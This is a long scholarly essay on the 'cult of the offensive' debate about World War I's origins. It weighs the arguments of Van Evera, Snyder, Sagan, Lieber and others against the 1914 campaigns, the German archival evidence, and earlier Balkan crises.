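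This argument depends on how large an advantage defenders have. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Central Powers have 12 armies, and France and Russia have 8 each. If France will only defend, nearly all 12 can march against Russia, outnumbering it by almost 1.5 to 1. If an attacker needs 1.4 to 1 to win, Russia loses. If France threatens to attack, the Central Powers have to keep about 6 armies in the west, and the other 6 can't beat Russia's 8. But if an attacker needs 2 to 1, Russia can hold out against all 12 armies by itself and doesn't need a French attack.

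The case for France and Russia attacking to save each other therefore depends on the offense-defense balance. If the defense was as strong as Van Evera believed, each could have survived behind its own trenches. Sagan replied that the defense had the advantage in 1914, but that enough troops could still take a position. His argument works better for small allies. A state with one army facing three will lose whether Van Evera or Sagan is right about the strength of the defense, unless somebody draws the attackers away. Van Evera acknowledged in 1998 that a state may need offensive forces to defend its allies.

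Sagan also argued that Germany's plan came from three particular weaknesses on the other side, not from a general enthusiasm for attack. Russia mobilized slowly, which gave Germany time to fight France first. Belgium had left the railway junction at Liège poorly protected, which made a fast advance into France look possible. And nobody could be sure that Britain would fight.

### Britain's unclear commitment

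German leaders received contradictory reports about British intentions throughout July, so the politicians could believe they were risking a continental war but not a world war. Some historians think only wishful thinking could have produced this belief, because Britain had guaranteed Belgium's neutrality and had supported France in two earlier crises. Sagan replied that France and Russia were uncertain too. This is a good reply, because the French had every reason to read British intentions closely, and wishful thinking would have led them to expect British support. If he is right, a firm British threat early in the crisis would probably have deterred Berlin. Britain's position became clear only around July 30, when the military plans left diplomats little time to act on it.

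A British threat to join the war could have deterred Germany only by influencing the Kaiser and his chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg. The German army had always assumed that Britain would join in, and it sped up its schedule so that fewer British troops could reach the French lines in time. An earlier warning might have made Bethmann Hollweg more cautious, but it might also have made the general staff more impatient.

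Britain's reasons for hesitating are a problem for the theory that the cult of the offensive caused the war. Christensen and Snyder describe Britain as the power with the safest position and the most limited commitment to its allies. The Channel and the fleet protected it, and its leaders could reasonably expect France and Russia to contain Germany. In February 1912 David Lloyd George, then chancellor of the exchequer, expected a German offensive in France to bog down in a stalemate, so that a modest British effort would be enough. He was right about the stalemate, so if confidence in the defense encouraged Britain to keep its options open, and Britain's silence encouraged Germany, then a correct view of the offense-defense balance also contributed to the war.

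### Snyder and Sagan

Snyder and Sagan debated this question in *International Security* in the winter of 1986–87, in an exchange of letters titled "The Origins of Offense and the Consequences of Counterforce." "Counterforce" refers to the nuclear debate, in which Sagan and Van Evera drew opposite policy lessons from their readings of 1914. Sagan thought that weapons able to hit Soviet forces would make America's promise to defend its allies more credible.

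In the 1990 article with Thomas Christensen, Snyder accepts that alliances and offensive plans went together but argues that belief in the offensive had tightened the alliances. They call this chain-ganging, because when prisoners are chained together, one who stumbles off a cliff drags the rest along. Statesmen who think conquest is slow can wait and are tempted to let others do the fighting. On this account, France and Russia felt they needed early offensives partly because they overestimated what a German offensive could do.

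The history gives this some support. France and Russia had been allies since the 1890s, but in 1909, when Russia confronted Austria-Hungary over Bosnia, France offered very little help. As late as 1910 Russia's planners resisted a hasty attack on East Prussia. By November 1912 the French war minister was complaining to the Russian attaché that Russia had reacted too weakly to Austria's partial mobilization. The alliance was the same throughout, so it can't by itself explain why the partners now wanted to attack at once.

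But Christensen and Snyder attribute the change in French policy mainly to the fear that Russia would abandon France. Russia had given France only lukewarm support in a 1911 crisis with Germany over Morocco, and afterwards the French thought war with Germany was nearly inevitable. They came to fear losing Russia more than fighting over a Balkan quarrel. The new offensive doctrine reinforced this, but a French government that expected the trench warfare Bloch predicted would still have wanted Russian help against a larger Germany.

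Each side of the debate conceded an important point. Sagan agreed with Van Evera and Snyder that France's Plan XVII was likely to fail. Christensen and Snyder wrote that it would be "too simple" to say the German strategy rested on an erroneous belief in offensive advantage. In their account, Schlieffen knew that entrenched defenders had the advantage in a firefight and that railways helped a country defend its own territory. He overestimated his own army's offensive power somewhat and France's greatly. His mistake was partly that he underestimated German defenses in the Saar, which he thought the French could overrun fairly easily if most of the German army went east.

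Neither position rules out a compromise. An army can hold its own frontier, keep a reserve for a counterattack, and advance later to help an ally, if the ally lasts long enough. The elder Moltke had favored a similar plan, with a limited attack on Russia and a defense in the west. How long the allies would have lasted depends partly on the fighting itself.

### The campaigns of 1914

By the end of 1914, every continental great power had attempted its planned attack. The figures below are rounded, and historians' estimates of losses vary a good deal.

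| Campaign | Attacker | Movement | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorraine and the Ardennes, August | France | Short advances, then retreat | Over 200,000 French killed, wounded and missing in August |
| Belgium and northern France, August–September | Germany | About 300 miles of marching, then at least 40 miles back | About 300,000 Germans |
| East Prussia, August–September | Russia | Invasion, then expulsion | Over 90,000 Russian prisoners at Tannenberg alone |
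| Galicia, August–September | Austria-Hungary and Russia | Austrians driven back about 100 miles | Over 300,000 Austro-Hungarians and 200,000 Russians |
| Serbia, August–December | Austria-Hungary | Three invasions, all repelled | About 225,000 Austro-Hungarians |

The French attack comes closest to what the theory predicts. Two French armies with about 450,000 men advanced into Lorraine against about 345,000 Germans, and the Germans drove them back on August 20. Two days later, French columns met German troops in fog in the Ardennes. About 27,000 French soldiers died on August 22, the deadliest day in the history of the French army.

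The French attacked with poor reconnaissance and often without waiting for their artillery, so their failure doesn't prove that a competent attack would have failed. But the Germans, who had a different doctrine, also failed when they attacked over nearly the same ground soon afterward. They tried to break through toward Nancy between late August and mid-September, and the French, now holding prepared positions with plenty of guns, stopped them with heavy losses.

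The fighting in Lorraine is also the best available test of the plan Schlieffen rejected. It suggests that Germany could have held the west against a larger French force, even with most of its army elsewhere. The test is imperfect because Joffre had to keep other troops facing Belgium, but it makes Schlieffen's fear of a French breakthrough look excessive.

A similar argument applies to France. RANE's *Echoes of the Great War Resonate a Century Later* (2014) suggests that France would arguably have done better to stay on the defensive and absorb the German attack, since Britain needed at least a year to send more than a small force and Russia was known to mobilize slowly. Slow allies can be a reason to wait, whereas Sagan saw exposed allies as a reason to attack. Which reason mattered more depended on where Germany struck first. Waiting would have left Russia in trouble if Germany had gone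 east, but Germany went west, and the French attack in Lorraine wasted men whom France needed in the north. Joffre expected the Germans to come west, so the alliance is a much better explanation for his wanting a Russian attack than for his launching a French one.

### How close the Germans came

Sagan's main evidence was the German advance. The plan sent the main force around the French forts, which avoided the frontal assault that critics had in mind, and brought the Germans to within about 30 miles of Paris in early September. Sagan thought it failed mainly because Moltke diverted troops to Alsace-Lorraine. Moltke also sent two army corps from the west to East Prussia. They were still on their way when the Germans won at Tannenberg, so they missed both that battle and the Battle of the Marne.

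More troops on the German right might have helped, but they would have had to share the same roads and supplies. The outermost army had marched about 300 miles in roughly a month. The Belgians had wrecked bridges and tunnels as they withdrew, and by September this army was some 80 miles ahead of its railheads. Meanwhile Joffre moved troops from Lorraine to Paris by rail, faster than the Germans could march, as the defender had done in some of Schlieffen's war games. The Germans on this wing outnumbered the troops facing them in late August, but by the first week of September the French and British had more men there. Joffre attacked the exposed flank, a gap opened between two German armies, and on September 9 they began to retreat.

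The Germans stopped behind the river Aisne and dug in. The French and British attacked them there and gained almost no ground, although they had just won a great victory and the Germans were exhausted.

Even if the campaign nearly succeeded, it may not have been a sensible risk. Suppose that, for Germany, a quick victory over France is worth 1, a long war against France, Russia and Britain is worth 0.2, and a successful defense in the west is worth 0.5. Attacking is then better only if the chance of a quick victory is above 37.5 percent. If Germany's planners valued a defensive war at only 0.3, because they doubted that Germany could last through one, the chance needed to be only 12.5 percent. Officers could therefore choose to attack while thinking the attack would probably fail. If they were too pessimistic about a defensive war, attacking was a mistake even if they judged the chance of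 a quick victory correctly.

### The war in the east

Russia attacked East Prussia before its supply trains were ready, to affect the fighting in France before it was over. Christensen and Snyder cite Soviet archival research that found France had not required the change of plan in return for railway loans. Two Russian armies, together roughly twice as strong as the Germans facing them, advanced on either side of a chain of lakes. The Germans left a thin screen in front of one army and moved most of their men, partly by rail, against the other. They surrounded it near Tannenberg between August 26 and 30, losing fewer than 15,000 men.

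Tannenberg was a disaster for the Russian invaders, which seems to count for the defense, but the Germans defended their territory by attacking, marching around both ends of the Russian line. The Russians were also tired and hungry and sent some of their orders by uncoded radio, so the battle is weak evidence about what a properly supplied invasion could have done.

In Galicia, both sides attacked at once. The Austrians won the first battles in the north, but then lost the city of Lemberg and fell back to the Carpathian Mountains. The Russian victory also helped Serbia, as one would expect from Sagan's theory, because Austria-Hungary had to send troops from the Serbian front to Galicia in August. But the Serbs defeated three invasions mostly on their own, which suggests that a small ally could last longer than the planners assumed.

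The eastern front stayed more mobile than the western one after 1914. German and Austrian attacks in 1915 pushed the Russians back by as much as 300 miles. Soldiers on both fronts had machine guns, barbed wire and spades, but the eastern front was about twice as long, with fewer men per mile and fewer railways to bring up reserves. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to expect such differences. In its simple model of a ground invasion, adding forces on both sides helps the attacker when forces are small and the defender when they are large. An attacker needs some minimum force to exploit gaps, but once the defenders can cover the whole front there are no gaps left. The model fits the contrast between the crowded west and the emptier east, though it was not built to explain 1914. Planning to attack was more reasonable in the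 east than in the west.

### Commanders who make their own advantage

In *Technology, Military Advantage, and World War I* (1990), Jonathan Shimshoni objected to treating the offense-defense balance as fixed by technology. He argued that commanders behave like entrepreneurs, who try to change the market they find. A good general staff looks for a combination of weapons, doctrine and plans that will give it an advantage its rivals have not foreseen. According to Fearon, Shimshoni thought sufficiently creative officers could almost always engineer a good chance of winning an attack.

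Before 1914, the German army put a good deal of work into overcoming fortifications. Belgium's forts blocked the way, so the Germans secretly acquired huge howitzers to smash them, and the guns worked at Liège. The march around the French forts had the same purpose.

Fearon thinks Shimshoni confused the offense-defense balance with whether a particular state will do well if it attacks, which may depend on its skill or its numbers. The offense-defense balance is the difference between how well a state would do by attacking and how well it would do by defending, and a clever army may be better at both. If Germany's officers were better than everyone else's, they would also have beaten a French invasion more easily, so their skill changed the balance of power but not necessarily the offense-defense balance. The defender can also be an entrepreneur, as Joffre was in September 1914.

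Fearon's distinction keeps the concept usable, but Shimshoni's argument still weakens the charge of misperception. To plan an attack, Moltke had to believe that his army, with its plan and its howitzers, could beat France before Russia was ready, not that attack was generally easier than defense. Evidence about the average attack in 1914 is relevant to that belief but does not settle it.

### Measuring the balance

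Historians can't show that leaders misperceived the offense-defense balance without some idea of what it was. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it by comparing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. They think critics have exaggerated how hard this is to measure. The definition is clear enough, but it is hard to apply to 1914. In Lorraine, the French attacked with an advantage of about 1.3 to 1 and failed. Nobody knows whether they would have succeeded with better scouting or with an advantage of 2 to 1.

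Whether planning to attack was a mistake depends partly on how well one assumes the armies would fight. Fearon says that to judge a technology, one should assume that both sides use it as well as they can. Nuclear weapons, for example, favor the defense if each side hides them safely, but they would favor the attacker if both sides parked their bombers on exposed airfields. To predict what governments will do, one should instead look at the doctrines they actually have. The two methods lead to different conclusions about 1914. Two armies that used trenches and railways as well as possible would have been very hard to conquer. But Belgium had left gaps between its forts and the French left flank was weak, so an attack through Belgium had better prospects than the technology alone implies. A German officer who overestimated how much the technology favored attack could still have been right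 that the French were vulnerable.

Fearon prefers to judge the balance between offense and defense by how wars turn out. Long wars of attrition between equal opponents suggest that defense has the advantage, and short wars with decisive battles suggest that offense has it. By this standard, the First World War clearly favored the defense. But Fearon also finds that wars in Europe between 1815 and 1914 tended to be short and decisive. Officers who expected another such war were therefore following a real pattern, though they should have given more weight to the fighting in Manchuria. The method also works only after the war, too late to help anyone decide whether to attack.

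Van Evera counts diplomacy as part of the offense-defense balance, so that conquest becomes harder when other states are likely to join the victim. Fearon objects that this brings the theory close to a tautology, because states that act to prevent war will tend to have fewer wars. The broad definition would also make it too easy to show that leaders misperceived the balance. German politicians who hoped for British neutrality would count as having misjudged it, even though their mistake was about what the British cabinet would decide rather than about weapons such as machine guns.

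Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, sympathizes with the theory but proposes giving up on a single definition of the offense-defense balance. There may be different balances for the world, a region and a pair of states. This fits the evidence from 1914, when an attack had different prospects in Lorraine, Belgium and Galicia. But then there would be no single balance that all of Europe could have misperceived.

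Some beliefs can still be tested fairly because they were forecasts about particular operations. Schlieffen thought the French could break through in the Saar, but a smaller German force stopped them. Joffre thought his armies could win in Lorraine, and they lost. Russian planners thought they had to rush into East Prussia without their supply trains to save France from a rapid defeat, but the absence of the German corps sent east in response may have made little difference on the Marne. Foch had argued that better rifles would help the attacker, which was wrong however the attacker's advantage is defined. The belief that Germany could defeat France in six weeks is harder to judge, because the attempt came closer to succeeding than the others and because the judgment depends heavily on whether its planners expected it to work.

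## What the German archives show

For most of the twentieth century, historians had little direct evidence of whether Germany's planners expected to beat France in six weeks. British bombs destroyed the army archive at Potsdam in April 1945, along with nearly all the prewar plans. Historians had to rely mostly on the official history of the war and on books by retired General Staff officers who had used the archive in the 1920s. Several of these officers, including Wilhelm Groener and Hermann von Kuhl, argued that Schlieffen had left a plan that was certain to win and that the younger Moltke had ruined it. The main original document available to historians was Schlieffen's memorandum of 1905, which Gerhard Ritter found among papers in the U.S. National Archives and published in 1956.

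The officials who ran the archive between the wars had also been selective about what they published. *The Schlieffen Plan* (Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross, 2014) describes how a retired general asked in 1934 for another Schlieffen memorandum to be published, this one written in 1912 about a war against both France and Russia. The director refused. Schlieffen had wanted to march through the Netherlands, and publishing this would have hurt Germany in the argument over who had caused the war.

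One large collection survived, the working papers of the institute that wrote the army's official history. The Soviets took it in 1945 and returned it to East Germany in December 1988, so Western historians could use it once the Berlin Wall had fallen. It contains letters and recollections from officers who had worked on the plans, and an unfinished history of Schlieffen's planning by Wilhelm Dieckmann, who had read documents that later burned. Much of this evidence is second-hand. The military historian Robert Foley points out that Dieckmann saw only some of the planning documents and that his manuscript breaks off before it reaches the famous memorandum.

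*The New History of World War I and What It Means* (Lieber 2007) used the new research to attack the cult-of-the-offensive theory. Lieber claimed that German leaders expected a long and bloody war, that they had no bold plan for a quick victory, that fear of their enemies moving first did not cause them to attack, and that they provoked the war to dominate the continent. These claims rest on different evidence, so a reader can accept some without accepting the others.

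### What the General Staff expected

Lieber took much of his evidence about the expected length of the war from the German historian Stig Förster. In *Der deutsche Generalstab und die Illusion des kurzen Krieges, 1871-1914* (1995), Förster examined whether the General Staff shared the short-war illusion and argued that its leaders knew a long war was likely. His later English-language work, *Dreams and Nightmares* (1999), examines why Europe's best professional soldiers failed to prevent a long war.

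The elder Moltke, who had beaten France in 1870, thought nobody was likely to repeat his success because other countries now had the railways that had let Prussia assemble its army first. In 1890 he warned the German parliament that the next war might last seven years, or even thirty. His nephew told the Kaiser in January 1905, a year before taking over the General Staff, that a war with France would be a long struggle against a whole people, which no single battle would decide. According to Lieber, senior staff officers generally agreed that the war would turn into a series of huge, bloody battles if victory did not come quickly, and Schlieffen's war games never produced a reliable way to crush France by attacking.

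The younger Moltke's decisions are better evidence of what he expected than his gloomy remarks are. He took the Netherlands out of the war plan partly because he wanted a neutral neighbor through which Germany could import goods during a blockade. He called the country a windpipe, and Germany would hardly have needed those imports in a six-week war. The decision also made the advance harder, since about 600,000 men now had to pass through a corridor a few kilometers wide. Stein adds that Moltke wanted to stockpile supplies for a long war but that the War Ministry blocked him.

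Officials at the ministry thought modern economies were so fragile that whichever side lost the opening campaigns would give up. Schlieffen, too, was convinced that France could fall within weeks. In a 1909 article he argued that nobody could fight a war of attrition when keeping millions of soldiers cost billions. That expense was a good reason to dread a long war, but it did not make a short one likely. Some people in Berlin did expect a short war, but Moltke, who commanded the army in 1914, did not.

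Moltke expected a long war but thought the campaign against France might be short. In a December 1911 memorandum, he wrote that Germany could hope for an early decision there, because France had too few men in reserve to fight on for long after losing the first great battles. Russia, he thought, could retreat into the interior and drag the war out for an unforeseeable length of time. Lieber's evidence counts against the idea that German leaders expected everything to be over by autumn, but Moltke could still believe that the opening campaign in France would decide a great deal.

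The case for a short-war illusion has also weakened for other countries. The historian Lancelot Farrar popularized the idea in the 1970s, and by the 1980s most historians accepted it. David Morgan-Owen's review of the later research for 1914-1918-online finds no general expectation of a short war among any power's military or political leaders. Joffre wanted his first attacks to tie down German troops while Russia advanced, and did not expect them to win the war. In mid-August 1914 the British Admiralty ordered warships that could not enter service before mid-1915.

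An order for warships may only be a precaution. Some people in France and Russia hoped that British sea power would end the war within four months. But the British phrase "over by Christmas" is weaker evidence of optimism than it sounds, because it caught on after the war had begun, as a reproach to men who had not yet enlisted.

If German generals expected a catastrophe, their willingness to risk one needs explaining. Förster argues that officers owed their high position in German society to the claim that they could deliver victories, and would have endangered that position by admitting that they could no longer win a great war. His explanation is close to Snyder's argument that armies choose offensive plans to protect their own interests, and it holds even if no officer thought that attacking would be easy.

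### Was there a Schlieffen Plan?

Lieber's claim that Germany had no blueprint for quick victory draws on the work of Terence Zuber, a former U.S. Army major. In 1999 Zuber argued that the Schlieffen Plan had never been Germany's war plan. Schlieffen's memorandum called for 96 divisions when the army had only 72. It also left East Prussia undefended, although German intelligence thought Russia could still send about 25 divisions against Germany after losing to Japan. Zuber concluded that Schlieffen wrote the memorandum to show how many more soldiers Germany needed. Schlieffen took the memorandum home when he retired, and his daughters kept it after he died.

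Zuber looked for Schlieffen's real intentions in his war games. In the last one, in November and December 1905, Germany waited for its enemies to attack. Schlieffen started with 16 divisions in East Prussia. When 33 Russian divisions invaded on day 27, he brought up another 22 German divisions by rail and destroyed both Russian armies. On day 33 he began moving troops back to the west, and by day 42 he had surrounded the main French force in the Ardennes. According to Zuber, Germany's real strategy was to stay close to its own railways and counterattack, as it did in this game. He thinks retired officers invented the Schlieffen Plan after the war to blame Moltke for not following it.

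Several historians disagreed with Zuber, most of them in the journal *War in History*. Terence Holmes read the memorandum closely and found that it was more than a march on Paris, because Schlieffen had considered several possible French responses. Holmes later defended the troop numbers as well. Despite their long dispute, he and Zuber both think the memorandum was about a war against France alone and that the army of 1914 was too small to carry it out, but they disagree about whether Schlieffen intended anyone to try.

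Foley argued that a plan for fighting France alone made sense in 1905, when defeat and revolution had weakened Russia. Zuber found no trace of such a plan in Dieckmann's manuscript, but the manuscript does not cover the crucial year. Foley accepted that Zuber had corrected an older account, which held that Schlieffen had been committed since 1894 to attacking in the west first. Schlieffen also kept a workable plan for fighting alongside the Austrians in the east, and Austrian records support Zuber on this.

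The historian Annika Mombauer looked for evidence of the Schlieffen plan from before the end of the war, when nobody yet had a reason to invent it. In the volume by Ehlert and colleagues, she quotes officers' diaries from September 1914 that mention the plan. Groener, for example, wrote on September 13 that it had "temporarily been mislaid." The volume's editors quote General von Falkenhayn's diary entry of September 10, which says, "Schlieffen's notes have come to an end, and so have the wits of Moltke."

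Mombauer also shows that Moltke was planning to attack. In December 1912 he told the chancellor that Germany would have to violate Belgian neutrality to take the offensive against France. The following November he pressed the king of the Belgians to let the German army through. This is very hard to reconcile with a plan to wait for the French.

Gerhard Gross drew on German deployment orders that historians had thought lost, and on copies of Schlieffen's papers that General Boetticher had kept. These papers included maps from Schlieffen's last staff ride, an exercise in which officers played out a campaign. The officers had tried going around Paris to the west and to the east, so Schlieffen had tested the march that Zuber thought he had never tested. But Gross agreed with Zuber that the memorandum was not a finished war plan, and considered it guidance for Schlieffen's successor.

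Zuber has not changed his mind, and by his count the debate has run to seventeen articles. Most historians in the debate reject his conclusion, though they generally credit him with prompting useful research. The evidence best supports Mombauer's view that Germany went to war with Moltke's plan, which kept Schlieffen's march through Belgium and his aim of defeating France first. The plan was more flexible than its reputation suggests, since Moltke wrote that there would be no point in marching on through Belgium if the main French army came out to fight in Lorraine.

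Lieber is right that Germany had no infallible timetable for victory, but it did have a plan for beating France quickly. Little of the rest of his argument depends on Zuber's work, and the argument would be stronger without it. Zuber held that Germany had planned to defend itself, and that this discredited one of the main pieces of evidence for German guilt. If he were right about the plan, Lieber's claim that Germany provoked the war would be much less plausible.

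### Was Germany afraid of being too late?

Lieber argues that Germany's attack was not preemptive. The German government was preparing for war before Russia mobilized, and it welcomed the Russian order because it could now tell the public that the war was defensive. On July 31 Bavaria's military representative in Berlin, General von Wenninger, saw beaming faces and officers shaking hands in the corridors of the Prussian War Ministry.

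The timing of Germany's decision gives Lieber some support. A government mainly worried about its head start should not want its enemy to mobilize first, but German leaders waited for confirmation of the Russian order before announcing their own measures. Like the French, they gave up some time to look like the victim. Moltke was less patient, so the wait is better evidence of the chancellor's priorities than of Moltke's.

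According to Mombauer, Georg von Waldersee, a senior officer on Moltke's staff, wrote in September 1914 that the staff had dropped its eastern plan partly to stop politicians from interfering at the last minute and spoiling the chance of a war in the west. If he was telling the truth, the lack of an alternative in July 1914 was partly deliberate, which weakens the case that rigid timetables caused an accidental war.

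First-move advantage still mattered to how Germany fought, because its plan depended on taking Liège by surprise. Lieber's evidence is about Germany and does little to explain why Russia hurried. If Germany was determined to fight, Sazonov and his generals had better reason to fear a day's delay than if Germany had only been reacting to them.

### Domination or fear of decline

Lieber's claim about German aims revives an older dispute. In 1961 the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany had deliberately started the war to become a world power. In the forum by Jervis and colleagues, Trachtenberg reexamines the documents Fischer used and finds many of his interpretations exaggerated, while Schuker thinks most of them are convincing. Copeland agrees with Lieber that Germany preferred a continental war to a local one in Serbia, but he thinks its motive was preventive.

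Fear of decline fits the General Staff's pessimism better than ambition does. Mombauer thinks Moltke knew his plan had only a slim chance of success. Suppose he put the chance of winning at one in three. With those odds, he would have had little reason to start a war for control of Europe. But if he also thought war was certain by 1917, and that Germany would then have only a one in ten chance, fighting in 1914 would make sense. Lieber's evidence that the generals expected a terrible war therefore makes his account of their aims harder to believe.

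Lieber could reply that the two motives are compatible. Offensive realism, the theory he favors, holds that a state may try to dominate its neighbors because it sees no other way to be safe from them in the long run. This reply is reasonable, but it again makes fear a cause of the war, in this case fear of losing a war years later rather than fear of losing a few days in a race to mobilize.

German leaders also disagreed about which war they wanted. On August 1 a telegram from London seemed to offer British and French neutrality if Germany did not attack France. The Kaiser was delighted and told Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke protested that this was impossible. The Kaiser then ordered the advance into Luxembourg halted, and let it go ahead only that night, when he learned that the offer had been a misunderstanding. He would have been happy to fight Russia alone, which is hard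 to reconcile with a settled plan to conquer France and dominate the continent.

### The dispute between Snyder and Lieber

Snyder replied to Lieber the next year, and in *Correspondence* (Snyder and Lieber 2008) the two debated what the new history meant for defensive realism, the theory that states mainly want security and often come into conflict because of the security dilemma. Lieber had argued that scholars built much of the theory on a mistaken picture of 1914. The title of the exchange puts "New" in quotation marks, and some of the history is less new than the word suggests.

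Snyder's 1984 work already described German planners who knew what was wrong with their plan but talked themselves into it because they dreaded a long war. Such planners would be expected to have private doubts, so Förster's evidence of such doubts counts much less against Snyder's account than against the view that the generals were simply ignorant of modern firepower.

Lieber argues that German leaders went to war "with eyes wide open" and did not deceive themselves. In his view, a government that chooses war despite understanding the likely losses is an aggressor, and better information about trenches or railways would not have stopped it.

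The General Staff's rigged war game of 1912 supports Snyder. Moltke's decision to spare the Netherlands supports Lieber, because Moltke accepted a serious military risk to be ready if the quick victory failed. The same staff evidently protected its plan from criticism and also prepared for it to fail. I would expect this from people who could not think of a better plan, and it makes self-deception and clear sight harder to separate than either theory assumes.

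### Moving first in a long war

A government can expect a long war and still think it important to move first. An army that captures coalfields, factories and good defensive ground in the first month can use them for years. By the end of 1914 Germany held most of Belgium and a large part of France's coal and iron. Trench warfare had stopped the German advance, but it also protected these gains.

The model of two suspicious states can show the effect. In it, a state strikes first once it thinks the chance that its rival will strike is above 1 − *a*/*c*, where *a* is the advantage it believes it would gain by striking first and *c* is the loss it expects each side to suffer in a war. The numbers below are again only illustrative.

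| Expected war | Cost of war to each side | Believed first-move advantage | Suspicion needed before striking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.15 | 0.12 | above 20% |
| Long, with early gains worth no more than in a short war | 0.25 | 0.12 | above 52% |
| Long, with early gains worth more each year | 0.25 | 0.20 | above 20% |

Learning that a war will be long makes a leader much more cautious, unless he also thinks early conquests will decide it, in which case he is just as ready to strike as before. The General Staff seems to have been closer to the second case. Stein writes that German military leaders disagreed about how long the war would last but agreed on the need for a strong offensive. Fear of a long war was one of their main reasons for wanting to attack quickly. Lieber's evidence therefore counts much more strongly against the short-war illusion than against the belief in first-move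 advantage.

His claim about German aims is a stronger objection to that part of the theory. If Germany preferred war to peace whatever Russia did, it would have attacked even if it had known Russia was peaceful, and fear of being struck first would explain very little about its decision.

Van Evera argued in 1984 that his thesis holds under either view of German aims. If Germany fought out of fear, the cult of the offensive had made its neighbors look more dangerous, and if Germany wanted to expand, the cult had made expansion look possible. This is a good answer to Fischer, who thought Germany was trying to expand. It is a weaker answer to Lieber, who thinks the Germans wanted to dominate Europe and expected a long and bloody war, since leaders who expect such a war are not starting it because conquest looks easy.

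Van Evera could still say that they thought attacking gave them better odds than defending, and Moltke probably did think so. But an officer can believe this while expecting both to go badly. Someone who attacks because he thinks defense is hopeless has much less faith in the offensive than the officers Van Evera quoted.

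## Comparisons with other crises and races

In 1912 and 1913 Europe's general staffs held much the same beliefs about attack as they did in 1914, but the crises of those years ended without a general war. One war can't show that a belief causes wars, so the theory also needs testing against crises that ended peacefully and other periods when governments misjudged a rival.

### The crises before 1914

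In *Why 1914 but Not Before?* (2021), Levy and Mulligan compare the July crisis with three earlier Balkan crises. In late 1912 Austria-Hungary strengthened its forces to keep Serbia from gaining an Adriatic port. In spring 1913 it threatened Montenegro, which had captured the town of Scutari. That October it gave Serbia eight days to withdraw its troops from Albania. Serbia and Montenegro gave way, and Russia did not fight for them.

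Russia came closest to mobilizing in November 1912. Sukhomlinov, the war minister, obtained the tsar's approval for a partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary. The prime minister, Vladimir Kokovtsov, then persuaded the tsar that this would bring war with Germany, and Russia instead kept some conscripts in the army for another six months. Nicholas II faced almost the same choice in July 1914 and chose to mobilize.

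Levy and Mulligan argue that conditions that hardly changed between these crises can't explain why war came in 1914 and not before. They point to two changes. First, the Balkan Wars of 1912–13 nearly doubled Serbia's territory, which alarmed Austria-Hungary, and Bulgaria's defeat left Russia more dependent on Serbia in the region. Second, Princip's assassination of Franz Ferdinand gave Austria-Hungary a reason for war and removed the most powerful opponent of war in Vienna. By the historian Hew Strachan's count, Conrad proposed war with Serbia 25 times in 1913 alone, and the archduke had helped to hold him back.

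Their objection applies to the cult of the offensive and to any other slowly changing cause, such as nationalism. One possible reply is that the war plans did change. Van Evera says the trend toward offensive doctrines culminated in France's Plan XVII in 1913 and Russia's Plan 20 in 1914. Moltke also dropped his eastern plan in 1913, though he did so before the October crisis, which still ended peacefully. A better reply is that belief in a first-move advantage is dangerous only once the great powers begin to mobilize against each other. None of them ordered general mobilization in 1912 or 1913, so no government had to decide how much harm a day's delay would do.

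A slowly changing cause can also raise the risk in every crisis without producing a war in most of them. Suppose Europe went through six serious crises before July 1914, two over Morocco, one over Bosnia and the three above, and that these and the July crisis each had the same chance of ending in general war. If that chance was 5 percent, the probability of six peaceful outcomes followed by a war is 3.7 percent. If the chance was 20 percent, the probability is 5.2 percent, and if it was 50 percent, only 0.8 percent. The record therefore counts against the idea that the cult made war likely in every crisis, but it is consistent with both a cause that quadrupled a small risk and one that had no effect. Levy and Mulligan would add that the risk was not the same each time, because the Balkans and the government in Vienna had changed.

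### Everyone's favored year

The continental powers also had their own reasons to prefer 1914 to a later year. Snyder (2014), in *Better Now Than Later*, asks how all of them could have seen it as a favorable moment for war. This is a puzzle for theories of preventive war, because relative power can't decline on both sides at once. If Germany's chances were getting worse, France's and Russia's should have been getting better, which should have made those two want to wait.

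Snyder's answer is that worries about allies and domestic politics shaped each power's calculations, according to *Jack Snyder in International Security on the Origins of World War I*, a summary by his research institute, SIWPS. In France, for example, the left gained ground in the spring 1914 elections, and many of its deputies wanted to undo the three-year service law of 1913. France also couldn't be sure that Russia would fight in a war that began over a French interest such as Morocco. A crisis over Serbia removed that doubt, just as it assured Germany of Austrian help.

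In a hypothetical example, France thinks it has a 50 percent chance of winning a war in 1914 with Russia's help and a 10 percent chance alone. By 1917, Russia's growth will raise the joint chance to 60 percent, but France thinks Russia is only 50 percent likely to join a war then. That gives France a 35 percent chance of winning in 1917, so it prefers to fight in 1914. Germany also prefers 1914, because it puts its chance of winning at 50 percent that year and 40 percent in 1917, when it expects Russia to be stronger. The two countries' estimates for 1917 add up to only 75 percent, so unless both think a stalemate is likely, at least one is too pessimistic.

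The bargaining theory of war, which Snyder's article criticizes, can readily explain a war between two governments confident of winning. It has more trouble with this example, in which both governments are pessimistic about the future and neither needs to think that attack is easy. Doubts about allies can give a government a reason to fight now rather than later, even when everybody understands how trenches and machine guns favor the defender.

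In *Everyone's Favorite Year for War—or Not?* (Snyder and Levy 2015), Levy and Snyder dispute whether all the powers favored war in 1914. If some did not, there is no puzzle about why they all chose the same year. Russia is the weakest case for Snyder, since it had three years of rearmament ahead and had backed down in the Balkans before.

### Van Evera's three tests

Van Evera made the broadest attempt to test the theory beyond the 1914 case. His 1998 article examines Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States since 1789. He chose them partly because the offense-defense balance, or beliefs about it, varied sharply over time in each. For Europe, he asked whether weapons, doctrine, geography and social order favored attackers, whether strong neutral states would help the victim, and whether defensive alliances worked. He then asked what elites believed about the same things and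 combined the answers.

| Period | Side that conditions favored | Side that elites thought they favored | War among great powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Neither clearly | Neither clearly | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Attack | Attack | High |
| 1815–1856 | Defense | Defense | Low |
| 1856–1871 | Attack | Attack | Medium |
| 1871–1890 | Defense | Defense | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defense | Attack | High |
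| 1919–1945 | Attack | Attack | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defense | Defense | Low |

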